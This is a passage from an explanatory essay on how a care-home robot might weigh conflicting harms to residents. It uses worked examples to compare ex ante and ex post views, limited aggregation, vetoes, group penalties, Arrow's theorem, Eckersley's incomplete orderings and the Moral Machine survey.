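| Squeeze past | 100 | 6.9 |

The robot waits if it uses the first column and squeezes past if it uses the second. Leben's algorithm resembles the second column because it compares chances of survival rather than the deaths that might follow.

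Philosophers call these the ex post and ex ante views, which differ on what we owe each person. On the ex ante view, we owe each person good prospects. Cleo's expected displeasure is lower if the robot squeezes past than if it waits (6.9 against 30), so a robot that waited for her sake would act against her interests as well as everyone else's. On the ex post view, what matters is how people end up. If the robot squeezes past 500 times at a 2% risk each time, about ten people will fall, and having had good prospects won't help them.

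The two views also differ about chance. Beckers and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with one that gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of being harmed. The expected harm is the same, but psychologists have found that people are especially troubled by singling out one victim. The ex ante view can explain this, because nobody has terrible prospects under the second policy. Norcross thinks singling out a victim makes no moral difference. He imagines a law that condemns two people whose names were drawn from the electoral roll a few minutes earlier, and another that has officials draw the two names the day after it passes. Both laws kill two people, and drawing the names later doesn't seem to make the second law any better.

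The ex post view also has a problem if the robot gives weight to every possible outcome, however unlikely. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, points out that someone who always avoided the worst possible result would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane there might crash. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, which extends his approach to home-care machines, warns that a robot needs a threshold for how likely a harm must be before it counts, because any action could lead to some harm. The 1% probability cut-off described earlier is one such threshold.

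### Counting only the harms that come close

Many people reject both the sum's answer about headaches and the worst-off rule's indifference to numbers. They think that enough cases of paralysis could outweigh one death but that no number of headaches could. This view is called limited aggregation. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends a version that works in three steps:

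1. Each person affected has a claim. It is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be.
2. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side.
3. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count, weighted by their strength.

Voorhoeve tests whether a claim is strong enough to count against a stranger's by imagining the person choosing between the two, with as much concern for herself as morality allows. She may save herself from paralysis instead of saving a stranger's life, though giving up her legs would be admirable. She may not let a stranger die to spare herself a headache. A claim to avoid paralysis therefore counts against a claim to be saved from death, but a claim to avoid a headache does not.

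In an online survey of 532 people, 63.9% gave this pair of answers. Another 31.2% said that no number of either harm could outweigh a death, as the worst-off rule implies, and only 4.1% agreed with the sum in both cases. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve warns that they may not be typical even of philosophers.

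In the harder case, no resident could decently insist on hot supper while Cleo lay with a broken hip. The late suppers therefore don't count, and the robot fetches the painkillers. In the corridor, if squeezing past is ruled out, Cleo would lose 30 points from the horn, and Ana and Ben would each lose 25 from waiting. These claims are close enough to count, so the robot adds them up and sounds its horn. (It would wait if Cleo's points got more than 1.67 times the weight because the horn would leave her worse off than anyone else.)

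The philosopher Joe Horton argues that every limited aggregation view faces a "fatal dilemma". Hart describes its two horns in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. On the first, a losing group can overtake a winning group even though the winning group has gained more and stronger claims. On the second, we can combine two losing groups into a winner and two winning groups into a loser.

A simple version of the care-home case illustrates both. Suppose the strength of a claim is the number of points that help would save, and a claim counts if it is at least half as strong as the strongest one on the other side. The robot can go to the east wing, where three residents have toothache (50 points each), or the west wing, where seven are waiting for supper (25 points each). The supper claims count because 25 is half of 50, so the robot goes west, by 175 points to 150. Then it learns of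 three more residents, all in severe pain. One is in the east wing with a claim of 80 points, and two are in the west wing with claims of 90 each.

On their own, the new claims would also send the robot west, by 180 points to 80. But the east wing's strongest claim is now 80, so the suppers no longer count. The toothaches still count, because 50 is more than half of 90. East now has 230 points to west's 180, so the robot goes east.

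Hart argues that the dilemma is not a real one and is not fatal, but Horton's *Partial aggregation in ethics* (2021) finds that views of this kind struggle with such cases. This is a practical problem for a robot because its choice depends on how its software groups requests. It goes west both times if it handles the toothaches and suppers as one decision and the severe pain as another, but east if it handles them all together.

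### A veto for each person

The designers could instead let any resident veto an action that would put her at 50 or worse. Cleo would veto supper first, and she would veto the horn. If possible results count, she could also veto squeezing past, which would leave only waiting.

A veto protects a minority well, but one very sensitive person could block every action. Suppose Ben becomes so anxious that late food, loud noises and the sight of the robot passing close to someone all put him above 50. He then vetoes all three actions, and the robot needs a fallback, as it did when every option exceeded the cut-off. A block becomes more likely as the number of people grows. If each of 40 residents independently has a 5% chance of vetoing an action, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. Residents would also have a strong reason to exaggerate, since a single high score would be enough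 to block an action.

A milder version compares people's objections and acts on the strongest one. Voorhoeve calls this the non-aggregative approach, in which we compare each person's claim with each competing claim, one at a time. If squeezing past is ruled out, Cleo's objection to the horn (30 points) is stronger than Ana's or Ben's objection to waiting (25 points), so the robot waits. This version always permits at least one action, but it ignores how many people object, so the robot would still wait if 40 hungry residents each had a 25-point objection.

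### Harm to groups

All of these methods are based on harm to individuals, but harm can also fall mainly on one group. If the robot always serves the top floor last, the residents there get all the cold lunches, yet the sum is the same as if those lunches were spread around the building. Beckers and colleagues therefore add up the harm to individuals, plus a penalty, α, if a listed group suffers disproportionately, meaning that the average harm to its members exceeds the average for everybody by more than a set amount, β.

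Suppose a hospital could kidnap Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Adding up well-being favours doing so. There are two proposed ways to avoid this result. The first is to take everyone's present state of health as the default, so that taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. This works only if the patients' default includes dying of their illnesses. If their default is staying alive, leaving Billy alone arguably harms five people. The second is to treat Billy as a group of one, so that taking his organs triggers the penalty for harming a group disproportionately.

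Suppose the lunch robot's designers list each resident as a separate group and set β at 20. They measure harm relative to lunch arriving on time, when everyone is at 5. Waiting does 75 points of harm, spread evenly. The horn does 55 points, all to Cleo, which puts her about 37 above the average of 18. Because the horn does 20 fewer points of harm in total, any penalty above 20 points makes waiting the better choice.

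In the broken-hip case, if the baseline is prompt painkillers and hot supper for everyone, serving supper first does 90 points of harm and fetching the painkillers first does 1,000. The penalty would have to exceed 910 to change the robot's choice, and it would have to rise by 25 for each extra resident. Beckers and colleagues say that designers can make the penalty so large that the robot always prefers an action that harms no listed group disproportionately. But the penalty is the same whether an action disproportionately harms one group or five, so if every action disproportionately harms at least one, the robot compares only the sums.

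With a penalty of 30, and a sum to choose among any actions that survive the vetoes, the five methods give these results:

| Method | Corridor, by expected displeasure | Corridor, by worst possible results | Broken hip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Squeeze past | Sound the horn | Supper |
| Worst-off rule | Squeeze past | Wait | Painkillers |
| Limited aggregation | Squeeze past | Sound the horn | Painkillers |
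| Veto at 50 | Squeeze past | Wait | Painkillers |
| Sum with group penalty | Squeeze past | Wait | Supper |

If the robot uses expected displeasure, it goes past Cleo under every method, because no other action gives anyone better prospects. Her safety in the corridor therefore depends more on the choice between ex ante and ex post than on the choice of method.

### When the robot knows only the order

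The methods so far need scores, or at least a way to compare one person's position with another's. A robot that could only ask each resident to put the options in order would have much less to work with. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved how little can be done with such rankings. We might want a method of combining them to meet four conditions:

- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
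- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options, no method can meet all four of Arrow's conditions and always produce a complete, transitive ranking.

Majority voting fails because it can go round in a circle. Suppose that one day the residents rank the options like this:

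| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Wait | Horn | Squeeze past |
| Ben | Horn | Squeeze past | Wait |
| Cleo | Squeeze past | Wait | Horn |

Waiting beats the horn by two votes to one, the horn beats squeezing past, and squeezing past beats waiting.

Giving each option points for its place in each person's ranking avoids the circle but breaks the third condition. If squeezing past is impossible, and Ana and Ben prefer the horn to waiting while Cleo prefers waiting, then one point for each first place gives the horn a 2 to 1 win. A third option, taking the food back to the kitchen, changes the result if Ana and Ben rank it last and Cleo ranks it between waiting and the horn. With two points for first place and one for second, the horn and waiting now tie at 4, although everyone still ranks those two in the same order as before. Always copying Ben's ranking would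 meet the first three conditions, but it would make Ben a dictator.

The theorem doesn't rule out every practical use of rankings. If the residents all agree on how the options run from least to most intrusive, and each prefers options closer to her favourite, a majority vote among an odd number of them can't produce a circle. The theorem also doesn't apply in the same way to a robot that has more information than rankings. Adding up people's displeasure avoids the problem if its units are comparable between people, and a version of the worst-off rule avoids it if its levels are comparable. This is a good reason to attempt these difficult comparisons instead of settling for a vote.

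Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, likewise thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to machines, because it results from two constraints that machines may not face. The first is that we can't compare different people's preferences. The second is that people mustn't have a reason to misreport their preferences, though strictly this belongs to a related theorem about voting. The lunch robot might escape the first constraint, but its residents could still exaggerate.

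### Should a machine have a complete ordering at all?

Eckersley worries more about a different set of theorems about how to rank whole populations. One, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that any complete ordering of populations must have at least one of six troubling consequences. For example, if we maximise total well-being, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can rank above a smaller, very happy one. If we maximise the average, adding a few tortured people can rank above adding many people who are almost as happy as everyone else. The proof shows that principles which rule out all six consequences rank some populations in a circle.

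He concludes that machines that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a single complete ordering. They should instead leave some comparisons open or give a probability that one outcome is better than another. He also proves that when principles lead to a circle, the machine must leave at least two comparisons open, because if only one is open, transitivity determines it from the others. If the machine uses probabilities, a circle with three steps means accepting at least a one-in-three chance of violating one of the principles. In general, the minimum is 1 divided by the number of steps.

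The theorems about populations hardly apply to a lunch robot, which doesn't affect who will exist. Eckersley has in mind weapons, risk assessment in criminal justice and the allocation of medical resources. He anticipates the objection that today's machines make only small decisions, and replies that the same tensions already arise in bureaucracies and in software that advises them.

The care home example gives some support for this. If the robot counts only claims at least half as strong as the strongest competing one, two toothaches (100 points) outrank Cleo's hip (90), and five late suppers (125) outrank two toothaches. But Cleo's hip outranks the suppers, because each supper is too weak a claim to count against it. The ranking is circular, like Arrhenius's, even though the same people exist in every case. If the robot leaves only the hip and the suppers unranked, it still ranks the suppers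 above the toothaches and the toothaches above the hip, so it must rank the suppers above the hip.

A robot that uses the sum avoids this circle because its ordering is complete and transitive, though many people would find that ordering wrong in the case of the hip. So the argument applies to everyday robots whose designers want to respect conflicting moral judgements, but it doesn't show that a complete ordering is impossible for them. Eckersley suggests that a machine could act when one option is clearly more likely to be best, and otherwise ask for supervision. That would be sensible for painkillers and supper if someone were there to ask, but calling a nurse for minor choices, such as between cold soup and a noisy trolley, would be a nuisance.

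### Who sets the ranking?

Each of these methods requires someone to make moral choices. One proposal is to ask the public, which *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) did on a huge scale. Visitors to a website saw pictures of a self-driving car that couldn't avoid an accident, and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Their choice determined which characters would die. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally.

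"The Moral Machine Experiment" collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences overall were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied between countries, which fell roughly into three clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan and Taiwan. The preference for humans over pets was weaker, and the preference for women stronger, in the "Southern" cluster, which included much of Latin America. People in countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. People in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to save characters of higher status.

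Some of the same researchers helped turn the answers into a working method. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu and colleagues, 2018) describes software that learned a model of each respondent's preferences and combined the models so that it could instantly simulate a vote on a new dilemma.

Critics object that the respondents were volunteers with internet access, many of them young, educated men, so even 40 million answers may not represent the respondents' countries. The design also forced people to choose between characters. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, found that when people could choose to treat different kinds of people equally, most did. The original answers may therefore show whom people favor when they have to discriminate, but not that they want cars to discriminate. Germany's ethics commission on automated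 driving had already ruled out distinctions by age or sex in 2017, and Geisslinger and colleagues left such characteristics out of their planner.

The dilemmas were also unrealistic, because respondents knew exactly who would die. Eckersley thinks such situations are a tiny part of what a car will face and have received too much attention. The hard question in the corridor was how to treat a 2% risk, and we can't answer it with a survey that leaves out probabilities.

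Even a perfect survey would measure only what people think. Leben points out that many people in the past grew up approving of slavery and torture, and that a machine learning from human judgements would also learn human prejudices. Awad and colleagues argued that policymakers need to know what people think, because citizens may reject machines whose ethics they don't share. They did not claim that the public should have the final word.

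A care home could ask the residents its robot serves to choose a method before they know who will be standing in the corridor, as Rawls's veil requires. But Cleo already knows that she walks slowly and is often in the way, and Ana knows that late meals are dangerous for her, so each would have a reason to favour the method that suits her. The robot will also have to pass residents with severe dementia, who may be unable to choose at all.
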